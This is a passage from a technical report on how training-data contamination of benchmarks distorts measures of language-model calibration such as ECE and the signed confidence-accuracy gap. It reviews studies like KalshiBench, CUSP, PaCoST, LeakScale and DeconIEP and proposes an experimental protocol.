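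The same method would work for ECE. For o3 on LifeEval, an evaluator could draw many random sets of 36 responses, each with the same mix of allowed errors as the "no evidence" group, and count how often ECE reached 0.050. LifeEval's exact probabilities remove the random variation from answers happening to be right or wrong, but individual errors still have little chance to cancel when 36 responses are spread over as many as 11 bins. Matching the allowed errors would also remove much of the difference in difficulty.

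### Correcting for labelling errors

If a detector's error rates are known, an evaluator can recover the signed gaps of the leaked and clean groups from imperfect labels, because the signed gap of a mixed group is the weighted average of the gaps of its parts. In example A, 300 leaked items have a gap of −0.01 and 700 clean items have a gap of +0.20. Suppose a detector flags 80% of the leaked items and 10% of the clean ones.

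| Group | Leaked items | Clean items | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 240 | 70 | +0.037 |
| Not flagged | 60 | 630 | +0.182 |

The evaluator sees only the group sizes and the measured gaps. The leaked share follows from the flagged share, 31%, and the error rates: (0.31 − 0.10)/(0.80 − 0.10) = 0.30. This gives the number of leaked and clean items in each group. Multiplying each measured gap by its group's size then gives two equations for the unknown gaps:

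$$240\,G_{\text{leaked}} + 70\,G_{\text{clean}} = 11.6$$
$$60\,G_{\text{leaked}} + 630\,G_{\text{clean}} = 125.4$$

Solving the equations gives −0.01 for the leaked items and +0.20 for the clean ones. Correcting ECE would require doing the same in every bin, with error rates for each bin.

The method assumes that flagged and unflagged leaked items have the same average gap, and that flagged and unflagged clean items do too. This assumption will often be wrong, because detectors are more likely to catch thoroughly memorised items. If the 60 missed items were only partly memorised, and the model answered them all correctly with a confidence of 0.60, the equations would give a clean gap of 0.16 instead of 0.20.

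The error rates must come from items known to be exposed or unexposed. In *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) describe the same kind of mixture for estimating the share of a benchmark that leaked. They require seen and unseen control items that match the benchmark, and a detector whose response to each kind of item does not depend on the leaked share. As a check, a classifier that reads only the text should be unable to tell the seen controls from the unseen ones. In one of their audits, the two kinds of controls came from different text collections, and all six comparisons failed this check.

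Shihab and colleagues also derive a lower limit on the leaked share that allows for sampling error in the audit and in both sets of controls. With 500 items in the audit and in each control set, and the error rates above, an audit that flagged 31% of items would show with 95% confidence only that at least 9% had leaked, although the true share is 30%. They describe the limit as valid but uninformative at the size of a typical audit.

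A weak detector makes the correction too noisy to use. If a detector flagged 55% of leaked items and 45% of clean ones, the flagged and unflagged groups would contain almost the same mix, and the equations would magnify any noise in their measured gaps. With 1,000 items, the standard error of the estimated gap on clean items would be about 9 percentage points, compared with 2 for the stronger detector. Most of the membership tests above are even weaker than this. CoDeC could have the same problem when used to flag individual items, because it gives similar scores to seen and unseen parts of the same dataset.

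### Detectors that use the correct answer

Some detectors score each item by the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. This score is high when the model is confident and right, and low when it is confident and wrong. Removing high-scoring items therefore removes confident right answers and leaves confident wrong ones.

Suppose a perfectly calibrated model answers 100 new questions, each with a confidence of 0.9, and gets 90 right. None of the questions leaked, but a contamination detector flags half of those the model got right.

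| Group | Items | Right | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Flagged as leaked | 45 | 45 | 1.00 | −0.10 |
| Labelled clean | 55 | 45 | 0.82 | +0.08 |

An evaluator would conclude that leakage had hidden 8 percentage points of overconfidence, when there was neither. The labelling correction would not help, because it assumes that detection errors are unrelated to the gap.

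Two of the four measures that Lan and colleagues use are of this kind, because they are based on the probability of the correct answer's tokens. Labelling items by whether an immediate answer is right has the same effect. Those two measures suit their purpose of comparing a whole benchmark with a reference set, but they are not suitable for choosing which items to include in a calibration test. Membership tests and CoDeC would have the same problem if the text they scored included the answer.

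Scoring only the question's wording avoids the direct link to correctness, but a weaker link can remain. Zarzecki and colleagues note that many texts are easy for a model to predict even if it never saw them. If simply worded questions are also easier to answer, removing them as exposed leaves a harder clean group, on which the model would probably be more overconfident.

Developers can also introduce this bias when they tune a detector. For Llama 3, Meta chose each benchmark's overlap threshold to maximize the difference between accuracy on the whole benchmark and accuracy on its clean part. If several thresholds differed only by chance, this rule would pick the one that happened to remove the most items the model got right, and the model would look more overconfident on the clean items than it is. Developers can prevent this by setting the threshold before they look at any answers.

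### Why finite data can't verify a low ECE

ECE is hard to estimate even with perfect labels and a large clean group. Token probabilities can take almost any value, so each exact confidence may occur only once in a test, and one answer is very little evidence of the accuracy at that confidence. Rossellini and colleagues proved that no method can guarantee a low ECE for every data distribution unless the model's confidence nearly always takes one of a limited number of values. Binning avoids this problem by measuring a different quantity, which can be much lower than the exact ECE.

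Stated confidence is easier to test because models usually round it. If a model uses only multiples of 5%, there are 21 levels, and the evaluator can estimate accuracy at each. *T-Cal* (2022) notes that in such cases the corrected squared estimate needs fewer items than the uncorrected one.

For other confidence signals, Rossellini and colleagues propose cutoff calibration error, the measure that finds the range of confidence with the largest error:

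$$\max_{\text{ranges } I}\; \left|\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i:\,p_i \in I} (c_i - p_i)\right|$$

Here pᵢ is the confidence in answer i, and cᵢ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if not. The measure needs no bins, and its estimate approaches the true value for any model as the test grows. However, the guarantee on its error is very cautious. With 95% probability, the estimate from n items is within 22.4/√n of the true value. This bound is 0.85 for 700 items and falls to 0.05 only at about 200,000.

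Typical errors are far smaller. For a perfectly calibrated model with 80% accuracy and many slightly different confidences near 0.8, the expected estimate of cutoff calibration error is about 0.02 on 700 items and 0.08 on 50. With ten equal-sized bins, the expected ECE would be about 0.04 on 700 items and 0.13 on 50. Small groups therefore inflate cutoff calibration error too, though less than ECE, so evaluators should still compare leaked and clean groups of the same size.

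A low cutoff calibration error also limits how much a user can lose by trusting the model's confidence. Suppose a hospital accepts answers with a confidence of at least 0.9, and assigns a loss of 0.9 to each wrong answer it accepts and 0.1 to each right answer it rejects. Rossellini and colleagues proved that no adjustment that keeps the order of the confidences could lower the average loss by more than twice the cutoff calibration error. If the true cutoff calibration error on clean items were 0.02, such an adjustment could lower the average loss by at most 0.04 per question, equivalent to accepting about four fewer wrong answers per hundred questions. The limit would apply to the hospital's new questions only if they resembled the clean items.

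## Testing calibration with new, rewritten and deliberately planted questions

Evaluators can know which questions were in a model's training data if they control exposure themselves. They can use questions about events after the model's training cutoff (the date its training data ends), keep questions private, reword public ones, or deliberately plant questions in the training data. Even then, the exposed and unexposed questions may differ in other ways.

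### Questions about events after the training cutoff

A model can't have memorised the outcome of an event that happened after its training data ended. Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, used this fact to build KalshiBench from yes-or-no questions on Kalshi, a US exchange where people bet on future events. Nel tested five models on 300 questions that closed after 1 October 2025.

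| Model | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Confidence minus accuracy | Reported ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.3% | 73.8% | +4.5 points | 0.120 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.3% | 73.7% | +9.4 points | 0.284 |
| Kimi-K2 | 67.1% | 79.4% | +12.3 points | 0.298 |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.3% | 80.1% | +14.8 points | 0.395 |
| Qwen3-235B | 65.7% | 81.7% | +16.0 points | 0.297 |

All five models were overconfident, but the reported ECEs probably exaggerate the differences between them. The prompt asked for the probability that the answer was "yes", so a model that was 90% sure of "no" should have written 10. GPT-5.2 wrote a number below 50 only once, although its scores imply it answered "no" about 230 times. It seems to have stated its confidence in whichever answer it chose.

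The ECE compares those numbers with how often the answer was "yes", which was 40% of the time. GPT-5.2's mean stated number was about 80%, and the 40-point difference is almost exactly its reported ECE. If the same numbers are read as confidence in its own answers, GPT-5.2 was overconfident by about 15 points, slightly less than Qwen3-235B. The scores of DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi-K2 and Qwen3-235B suggest the same confusion on some questions.

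KalshiBench can't show whether leakage affects calibration, because Nel didn't test the models on questions that closed before their cutoffs. The full collection has 1,531 questions going back to 2021, so an evaluator could add that comparison.

Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, did compare calibration before and after the models' cutoffs. Their benchmark, CUSP, turns 4,760 scientific results published between January 2024 and March 2026 into forecasting questions. Some ask whether a result will be achieved by a given date, and the answer is always "yes". Others ask about an altered version of the result, and the answer is always "no". The rest ask which approach will work, or when the result will appear. For three models and a random sample of 500 results, the supplement gives calibration scores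 without web search for results published before and after each model's cutoff.

| Questions | Model | ECE before | ECE after | Brier before | Brier after | Signed gap before | Signed gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real result | GPT-5.4 | 0.109 | 0.152 | 0.238 | 0.242 | +0.067 | +0.071 |
| Real result | DeepSeek R1 | 0.215 | 0.221 | 0.186 | 0.146 | +0.213 | +0.045 |
| Real result | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.401 | 0.448 | 0.370 | 0.391 | +0.401 | +0.448 |
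| Altered result | GPT-5.4 | 0.338 | 0.211 | 0.350 | 0.296 | +0.338 | +0.211 |
| Altered result | DeepSeek R1 | 0.497 | 0.564 | 0.397 | 0.442 | −0.039 | +0.141 |
| Altered result | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.187 | 0.193 | 0.266 | 0.213 | +0.053 | −0.119 |
| Approach | GPT-5.4 | 0.040 | 0.041 | 0.114 | 0.133 | +0.003 | −0.005 |
| Approach | DeepSeek R1 | 0.252 | 0.332 | 0.279 | 0.353 | +0.246 | +0.332 |
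| Approach | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.074 | 0.040 | 0.166 | 0.202 | −0.051 | −0.008 |
| Date | GPT-5.4 | 0.321 | 0.339 | 0.190 | 0.188 | +0.321 | +0.339 |
| Date | DeepSeek R1 | 0.497 | 0.278 | 0.280 | 0.156 | +0.494 | +0.278 |
| Date | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.311 | 0.251 | 0.171 | 0.131 | +0.311 | +0.251 |

These figures don't show a clear leakage effect. ECE was higher after the cutoff in eight of the twelve comparisons, the direction we would expect if leakage had hidden overconfidence on the earlier results. But twelve coin tosses would give eight or more heads 19% of the time. The Brier score and the signed gap each rose in six comparisons and fell in six.

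Publication before the cutoff also doesn't mean that a model remembered the result. Searching the web freely raised GPT-5.4's accuracy on approach questions from 85% to 97% for results published before its cutoff, so it evidently hadn't recalled all of those papers. Across the whole benchmark, the four models with results on both sides of the cutoff showed no consistent change in accuracy on yes-or-no questions, and all four scored higher on date questions after the cutoff. Only accuracy on approach questions fell consistently, by 3 to 6 points. Slight exposure to the earlier papers could explain that fall, but so could harder questions after the cutoff.

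Much of the miscalibration on the yes-or-no questions comes from a tendency to favour one answer. GPT-5.4 tends to answer "yes", and on results from before its cutoff it was overconfident by 7 points when they were real and 34 points when they were altered. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tends to answer "no" and showed the opposite pattern, with 40 points on real results and 5 on altered ones. The groups also range in size from 119 to 381 results, and small groups inflate ECE.

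CUSP includes models whose results could help distinguish the effect of exposure from the effect of changes in the questions. The training data of GPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 ended in 2023, before any of the results appeared. If those models were also worse calibrated on the later results, exposure couldn't be the reason.

### Private questions and Humanity's Last Exam

Private questions can cover ordinary facts and reasoning as well as future events. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested the stated confidence of 15 models on 200 private multiple-choice questions. Brier scores ranged from 0.103, for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, to 0.367, for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Guessing at 25% confidence would score about 0.19 on average, and five models did worse. A volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105.

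Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was severely overconfident on spatial reasoning and on recalling particular words from well-known books, but slightly underconfident on questions it had no way to answer, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question. A private test and a public test with different mixes of questions could therefore give different calibration scores even without any leakage.

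Even if a question is private, its source may be in the training data. One ConfidenceBench question asks for the fifth word of a chapter in a Harry Potter novel, and a model may have trained on the novel. ConfidenceBench also has no public counterpart, so it measures calibration on unpublished questions but not how much publishing them would change that calibration.

Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions, comes closer to providing a matched pair. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) introduced it in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* because models were already scoring above 90% on popular tests such as MMLU. Scale Labs, which publishes a leaderboard for the exam, describes 2,500 public questions and a private set of equal quality and difficulty. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025)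 explains that the private set is meant to detect overfitting if the public questions leak.

The encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* gives these leaderboard results from May 2026.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | 51% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38% |
| Muse Spark | 40.6% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67% |
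| Nova Pro | 4.4% | 80% |

The calibration error here is the square root of the average squared difference between stated confidence and accuracy across bins. With the same bins, it is at least as large as ECE, so the two aren't directly comparable. In 2025, most models had a calibration error above 70%.

The leaderboard can't show how much of the improvement since then came from leakage. Suppose a model states 80% confidence on every question and gets 40% right, so its calibration error is 40 points. If 10% of the questions then leaked, and the model got all of those right with the same confidence, its accuracy would rise to 46% and its calibration error would fall to 34 points. A genuine improvement in ability could produce the same numbers.

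Scores on the private set would help distinguish the two explanations, but the leaderboard uses only the public questions. For a fair comparison, the private set would also have to match the current public set. Scale Labs removed searchable questions and made other changes after community feedback, reducing the public set from 2,700 questions to 2,500. If the private set didn't go through the same process, it may now contain easier questions.

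Wrong answer keys also distort measures of calibration, because a model that confidently gives the true answer looks overconfident, while one that has memorised the wrong key looks well calibrated. *HLE-Verified* (2026) compares the accuracy and calibration error of eight models on the original exam and a corrected version.

### How new questions differ from old ones

New questions are often harder than old ones, because people write new benchmarks when models do too well on existing ones. Since overconfidence tends to grow with difficulty, a harder test can produce the pattern that evaluators expect from leakage. Suppose a model has seen neither test, and its mean confidence rises by only 3 points for every 10-point rise in accuracy. On the old test, its accuracy and mean confidence are both 85%. On the new test, its accuracy is 60% and its mean confidence is 77.5%. The model looks perfectly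 calibrated on the old test and overconfident by 17.5 points on the new one.

Evaluators can reduce this problem by matching old and new questions on subject, format and difficulty. They shouldn't use the tested model's own accuracy to match difficulty, because leakage may have raised it on the old questions. The accuracy of another model that wasn't trained on either set is a better guide.

A forecasting question requires recall if the event happened before the model's training cutoff and prediction if it happened afterwards, and matching can't remove this difference. Someone who knows a fact can reasonably be certain of it, but *Introducing FORECAST* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2025) points out that certainty about a future event is undesirable even if the forecast proves right. A model could be well calibrated on one task but poorly calibrated on the other.

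Yuan and colleagues compare a model's confidence with forecasts from Metaculus, a site where many people predict future events. This could in principle separate poor judgement from bad luck, but their formula makes the results hard to interpret as calibration. If the crowd gave the eventual outcome of a yes-or-no question a probability of P, the reference confidence is

$$C = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(1+\log_2 P)}}$$

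This is 0.5 when P is 0.5, but only 0.70 when P is 0.9 and 0.73 when P is 1. A model that agreed exactly with a crowd at 90% would therefore appear overconfident by 20 points.

Forecasting questions are also less independent than factual ones, since one election or market crash can settle many of them. Nel's 300 questions all closed within 46 days. Nel reduced the problem by keeping at most two questions from each recurring series, but an interval that treats every question as independent could still be too narrow.

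### Rewritten questions and PaCoST

Rewording a question keeps its subject and answer, and should keep its difficulty about the same. *PaCoST* (Zhang, Lin and Wan, 2024) uses rewording to test whether a model is more confident on a benchmark's original questions than on reworded versions.

1. A second model rewords each question without changing its answer.
2. The tested model answers both versions.
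3. The evaluator asks the tested model whether each of its answers is correct, and uses the probability of "Yes" as its confidence.
4. A paired t-test checks whether confidence is higher on the original wording.

If dᵢ is the confidence on original question i minus the confidence on its reworded version, the test statistic is

$$t = \frac{\bar d}{s_d/\sqrt{n}}$$

where d̄ is the mean difference, s_d is its standard deviation and n is the number of pairs. The method reports contamination if a difference this large would occur less than 5% of the time without any real difference in confidence.

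To validate the test, Zhang, Lin and Wan fine-tuned two models on the answers to 1,000 biology questions from a benchmark newer than the models. They kept another 400 questions out of training. The next table gives the p-values. A value below 0.05 counts as contamination.

| Model | Planted questions | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, contaminated | 0.00000006 | 0.92 |
| Mistral-7B, contaminated | 0.0002 | 0.75 |
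| Llama-2-7B, original | 0.12 | 0.92 |
| Mistral-7B, original | 0.46 | 0.72 |

The test gave the right result in all eight cases, and still did when each group had only 100 questions. These results are direct evidence that training on answers can raise confidence more on the trained wording than on a paraphrase.

The researchers then applied the test to ten open models on six popular benchmarks, using 400 questions from each benchmark. By their criterion, 24 of the 60 model-benchmark pairs were contaminated. If no benchmark had leaked, about three pairs would have crossed the threshold by chance, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the result. But nobody knows which benchmarks were in the training data, and the rewording may have made some questions less clear.

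A small p-value doesn't imply a large difference in confidence. If the standard deviation is 0.15, a mean difference of just 0.01 would be significant with 1,000 pairs but not with 100.

Even a large fall in confidence doesn't show miscalibration, because accuracy may fall too. In these constructed cases, a model's confidence and accuracy are both 0.95 on the original questions.

| Confidence on reworded questions | Accuracy on reworded questions | Signed gap | Interpretation |
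|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | Well calibrated on both versions |
| 0.80 | 0.95 | −0.15 | Underconfident on new wording |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | +0.20 | Overconfident on new wording |

PaCoST would give the same result in all three cases, since confidence falls by 0.15 each time. An evaluator only has to grade the answers to tell the cases apart. The method already collects an answer to each version, and the correct answer hasn't changed.

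Rewording questions also fails to remove much of the effect of contamination. Chai, Yu and Sakuma (2026), in *When Benchmarks Leak*, fine-tuned Mistral-7B on leaked MMLU questions. Its accuracy was 89.2% on those questions and 87.5% on paraphrases it hadn't seen, compared with 45.1% and 43.4% for models fine-tuned without the leaked questions. Similar calibration on original and reworded questions therefore doesn't show that a benchmark is uncontaminated, because memorised answers may help the model on both versions.

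Altering a question so that its answer changes makes a stricter test. In CUSP, when GPT-5.4 was given free web search, its ECE fell from 0.152 to 0.039 on results published after its cutoff, but rose from 0.211 to 0.527 on altered versions of such results. In one case, the model found a paper on metal catalysts and answered "yes" to a question about particles smaller than 2 nanometres, although the paper's abstract gave no such limit. Search provides the source during the test instead of in training, but a memorised source might mislead a model in the same way.

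### Planting questions in the training data

Planting lets the developer decide which questions a model sees and how often. If the developer chooses the questions at random, the planted and held-out questions differ in average difficulty only by chance. Wei and colleagues call planting "spiking" the training data, and use the planted questions to correct an accuracy score for contamination.

A predictor trained on questions with known exposure first estimates the probability πᵢ that question i leaked. The simplest correction gives less weight to questions that probably leaked. A second correction also uses another language model to predict whether the tested model would have answered each question correctly without the leak, then combines this prediction with the observed result according to πᵢ.

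On MMLU questions that leaked at random with at least 64 copies each, the second correction reduced the typical error in the accuracy score from 13.1 points to 1.8. When each question had leaked only once, the correction increased the error from 1.8 points to 2.3. The best leakage predictor had an AUROC of 0.56 on these single-copy questions, barely better than chance, and 1.00 on the heavily copied ones. When the leaked questions were the hard ones, the second correction still left an error of 15.4 points.

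About ten planted and held-out examples were enough to convert a leak-detection score into a probability of leakage. Passages from Wikipedia worked almost as well for this as benchmark questions, but predicting what the model would have answered took several hundred examples.

The first correction extends directly to the signed gap, because the signed gap is an average over questions. With pᵢ for confidence and cᵢ for correctness (1 or 0), it becomes

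$$\hat G = \frac{\sum_i (1-\pi_i)(p_i-c_i)}{\sum_i (1-\pi_i)}$$

The second correction would need one more prediction, since a leak changes confidence as well as accuracy. If p̂ᵢ and ĉᵢ are the predicted confidence and chance of a correct answer without the leak, the corrected gap is

$$\hat G = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \left[\pi_i(\hat p_i-\hat c_i) + (1-\pi_i)(p_i-c_i)\right]$$

Suppose a model answers a question correctly with 0.98 confidence, but the question has a 90% chance of having leaked. Without the leak, the model's predicted confidence is 0.80 and its predicted chance of answering correctly is 0.60. The question then contributes 0.9 × 0.20 − 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.178 to the average instead of −0.02.

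ECE is harder to correct because it depends on which bin each question falls into. If predicted confidence is right on average but varies too little, too many questions would fall into the middle bins. Wei and colleagues' leakage predictors also use the probability of the answer's text, so the predictors' errors may be related to whether the model is right. Researchers would need to use planted questions to measure how often this happens.

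A more direct first step would be to measure calibration in the paired Hubble models that Wei and colleagues used, where planted questions appear from 1 to 256 times. Comparing the two models in a pair on the same questions would show how exposure changes calibration and would require no new training.

### LeakScale and answers that models can't work out

In most planting experiments, a model can work out some answers without having seen them. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) prevents this by using 2,048 tasks that each have a code and four possible values, with a private list specifying which value is correct. Nothing in the task reveals the answer, so a model that hasn't seen the list can only guess, with a 25% chance of being right.

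Singh trained two adapters (small sets of additional weights) for each combination of model and programming language. Singh trained one on the answers to half of the tasks and the other on the answers to the remaining half. Each task therefore has one result from an adapter trained on its answer and one from an adapter that wasn't, so differences in difficulty between tasks don't affect the comparison. The next table also includes the effect on paraphrased tasks and on tasks with the same structure but different data field names.

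| Model and language | Accuracy, unexposed | Accuracy, exposed | Effect | Effect, paraphrased | Effect, renamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, SQL | 24.8% | 28.1% | +3.2 points | +3.2 points | +3.3 points |
| Mistral-7B, Python | 24.7% | 31.9% | +7.2 points | +7.5 points | +2.8 points |
| Gemma 4 31B, SQL | 25.0% | 35.7% | +10.7 points | +10.3 points | +5.6 points |
| Gemma 4 31B, Python | 25.0% | 29.2% | +4.3 points | +4.1 points | +4.5 points |

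The 95% interval for each effect excludes zero. The effect sizes apply to this training procedure, in which the adapters were fine-tuned on each answer 64 times but Singh applied them at less than half strength. They don't measure how much a typical leak in pretraining raises a score.

LeakScale would suit a calibration experiment because the correct confidence without exposure is known to be exactly 25%. An unexposed adapter that states 60% confidence is therefore overconfident by 35 points. If exposure raises accuracy from 25% to 36% and stated confidence stays at 25%, the adapter becomes underconfident by 11 points. Singh required models to return only the chosen value, so a new run would have to ask for confidence too.

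An evaluator can measure sample agreement without a new run, because Singh collected 16 answers to each version of each task. But if an unexposed model guesses at random among four options, the most common of its 16 answers has an average share of about 38% and is right only 25% of the time, which makes the model look overconfident by 13 points. The evaluator should therefore compare exposed and unexposed agreement rather than interpret either alone. More training runs would also help, since Singh trained only one adapter for each half of the tasks.

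### Removing the leak at inference time

Some methods try to suppress memorised answers while the model is running, so evaluators can keep using a contaminated benchmark. DeconIEP, by Chai and colleagues, makes small changes to the numerical vectors that represent a question's words. It trains a small network to choose changes that bring the contaminated model's output probabilities closer to those of a reference model with less exposure to the benchmark, usually the pretrained version.

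Chai and colleagues planted test questions in fine-tuning data and compared the resulting models with models fine-tuned without those questions. The table gives accuracy on questions that appeared three times in fine-tuning.

| Model and test | Without leak | With leak | With leak, question rewritten | With leak, DeconIEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, TruthfulQA | 28.7% | 97.6% | 97.6% | 53.3% |
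| Mistral-7B, MMLU | 45.1% | 89.2% | 88.6% | 45.8% |
| Qwen2.5, TruthfulQA | 55.5% | 97.6% | 97.6% | 62.0% |
| Qwen2.5, MMLU | 67.0% | 90.5% | 89.8% | 78.5% |
| LLaMA-3-8B, TruthfulQA | 47.4% | 98.6% | 94.3% | 53.6% |
| LLaMA-3-8B, MMLU | 57.6% | 92.1% | 88.6% | 74.1% |

DeconIEP removed much of the inflation in every case, but it brought accuracy close to the level without a leak in only some cases. Rewriting the questions barely helped. DeconIEP also lowered accuracy on an unrelated benchmark by 1 to 4 points.

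Correcting a model's accuracy for contamination doesn't necessarily correct its calibration score. DeconIEP pulls the output probabilities towards those of the reference model, so the resulting confidence partly reflects that model. Pretrained models are often better calibrated than fine-tuned ones, so the treated model could look better calibrated than the same model fine-tuned without leaked test data. TED, another method in the comparison, adjusts outputs by sampling repeatedly, so it would interfere directly with confidence measured by agreement between samples.

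Chai and colleagues already have the models needed to check this. An evaluator could compare the treated model's signed gap and ECE with those of the model fine-tuned without the leak, question by question. On clean questions, the treatment should change neither confidence nor accuracy. Until a method passes both checks, evaluators shouldn't treat its output as an estimate of calibration without leakage.

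Their results also show that a leak can affect held-out questions from the same benchmark. Training on leaked TruthfulQA questions raised Mistral-7B's accuracy on other TruthfulQA questions from 26.9% to 86.1%. Comparing only leaked and held-out questions in the contaminated model would miss most of that effect, so evaluators also need a model trained without the leak.

### A protocol for measuring the effect on calibration

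The following protocol is a synthesis of these designs, and none of the studies above carried out all of it.

1. **Write new questions and divide them at random.** Use the same subjects, formats and difficulty in each group. One group will be planted, one will stay fresh for testing, and a smaller fresh group will be for recalibration.
2. **Train two models.** Plant the first group, with answers, in one model's training data, varying the number of copies. Train a comparison model in the same way, but with unrelated text in place of those questions.
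3. **Test both models on both test groups.** Use identical prompts, and analyse token probability, stated confidence and sample agreement separately. State clearly whether the requested confidence refers to the model's own answer or to a particular outcome.
4. **Calculate the change in the signed gap.** With G for confidence minus accuracy, the effect of exposure is

$$D = (G_{\text{planted}}-G_{\text{fresh}})_{\text{exposed model}} - (G_{\text{planted}}-G_{\text{fresh}})_{\text{comparison model}}$$

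5. **Report ECE with intervals.** Use equal group sizes and the same bins. To calculate the intervals, resample whole questions, keeping both models' answers to each question together.
6. **Report risk at a fixed coverage.** Rank the planted and fresh questions separately, so that confidence can't score well merely by separating the two groups.
7. **Recalibrate on fresh questions only.** Fit the rule on the group reserved for this purpose, and judge it on the fresh test group.

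The subtraction in step 4 removes any difference between the groups that affects both models equally. If one group is harder and this raises both models' overconfidence by 5 points, D doesn't change. D also leaves out any effect of the leak on fresh questions. An evaluator can measure that effect by comparing the two models on the fresh group.

The following results are hypothetical, with 1,000 questions in each test group. Token probability is the measure of confidence, and the brackets contain 95% intervals.

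| Model and questions | Accuracy | Confidence | Signed gap | ECE | Risk at 50% coverage | Signed gap after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed model, planted | 0.93 | 0.91 | −0.02 | 0.03 (0.02–0.05) | 2% | −0.11 |
| Exposed model, fresh | 0.70 | 0.82 | +0.12 | 0.13 (0.10–0.16) | 21% | +0.01 |
| Comparison model, planted group | 0.72 | 0.81 | +0.09 | 0.10 (0.07–0.13) | 18% | −0.01 |
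| Comparison model, fresh | 0.70 | 0.80 | +0.10 | 0.11 (0.08–0.14) | 19% | 0.00 |

The effect of exposure is (−0.02 − 0.12) − (0.09 − 0.10), or −0.13. Relative to the comparison model, exposure raised accuracy on the planted questions by 21 points and confidence by only 8, so it lowered the signed gap by 13 points. If the four results were independent, the 95% interval would run from about −0.18 to −0.08. With 200 questions per group, the margin of error would be about 11 points, so an effect of this size would be barely detectable.

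The exposed model has an ECE of 0.03 on planted questions and 0.13 on fresh ones, so the first score is a poor guide to the second. The comparison model has similar scores on both groups, so difficulty can't explain the difference. The exposed model's risk is also lower on planted questions. When it answers only the half of the questions on which it is most confident, it gets 2% of the planted ones wrong and 21% of the fresh ones.

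On new questions, the exposed model is 2 points more overconfident than the comparison model. That difference is within the margin of error, so these results don't show that the leak affected calibration on new questions.

Recalibration nearly removes the exposed model's overconfidence on fresh questions but makes it underconfident by 11 points on planted ones. An evaluator who looked only at the leaked benchmark would wrongly conclude that the recalibration had failed.

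An outside evaluator can't carry out the second step on a released model. The closest substitute is to write new questions that match a public benchmark and compare the model with an older one whose cutoff predates the benchmark's publication. D then measures leakage only if differences between the two sets of questions would affect both models' signed gaps equally. They may not, since difficulty raised overconfidence on LifeEval much more in some models than in others. Matching the questions closely matters more here because they are no longer randomly assigned to the two sets.
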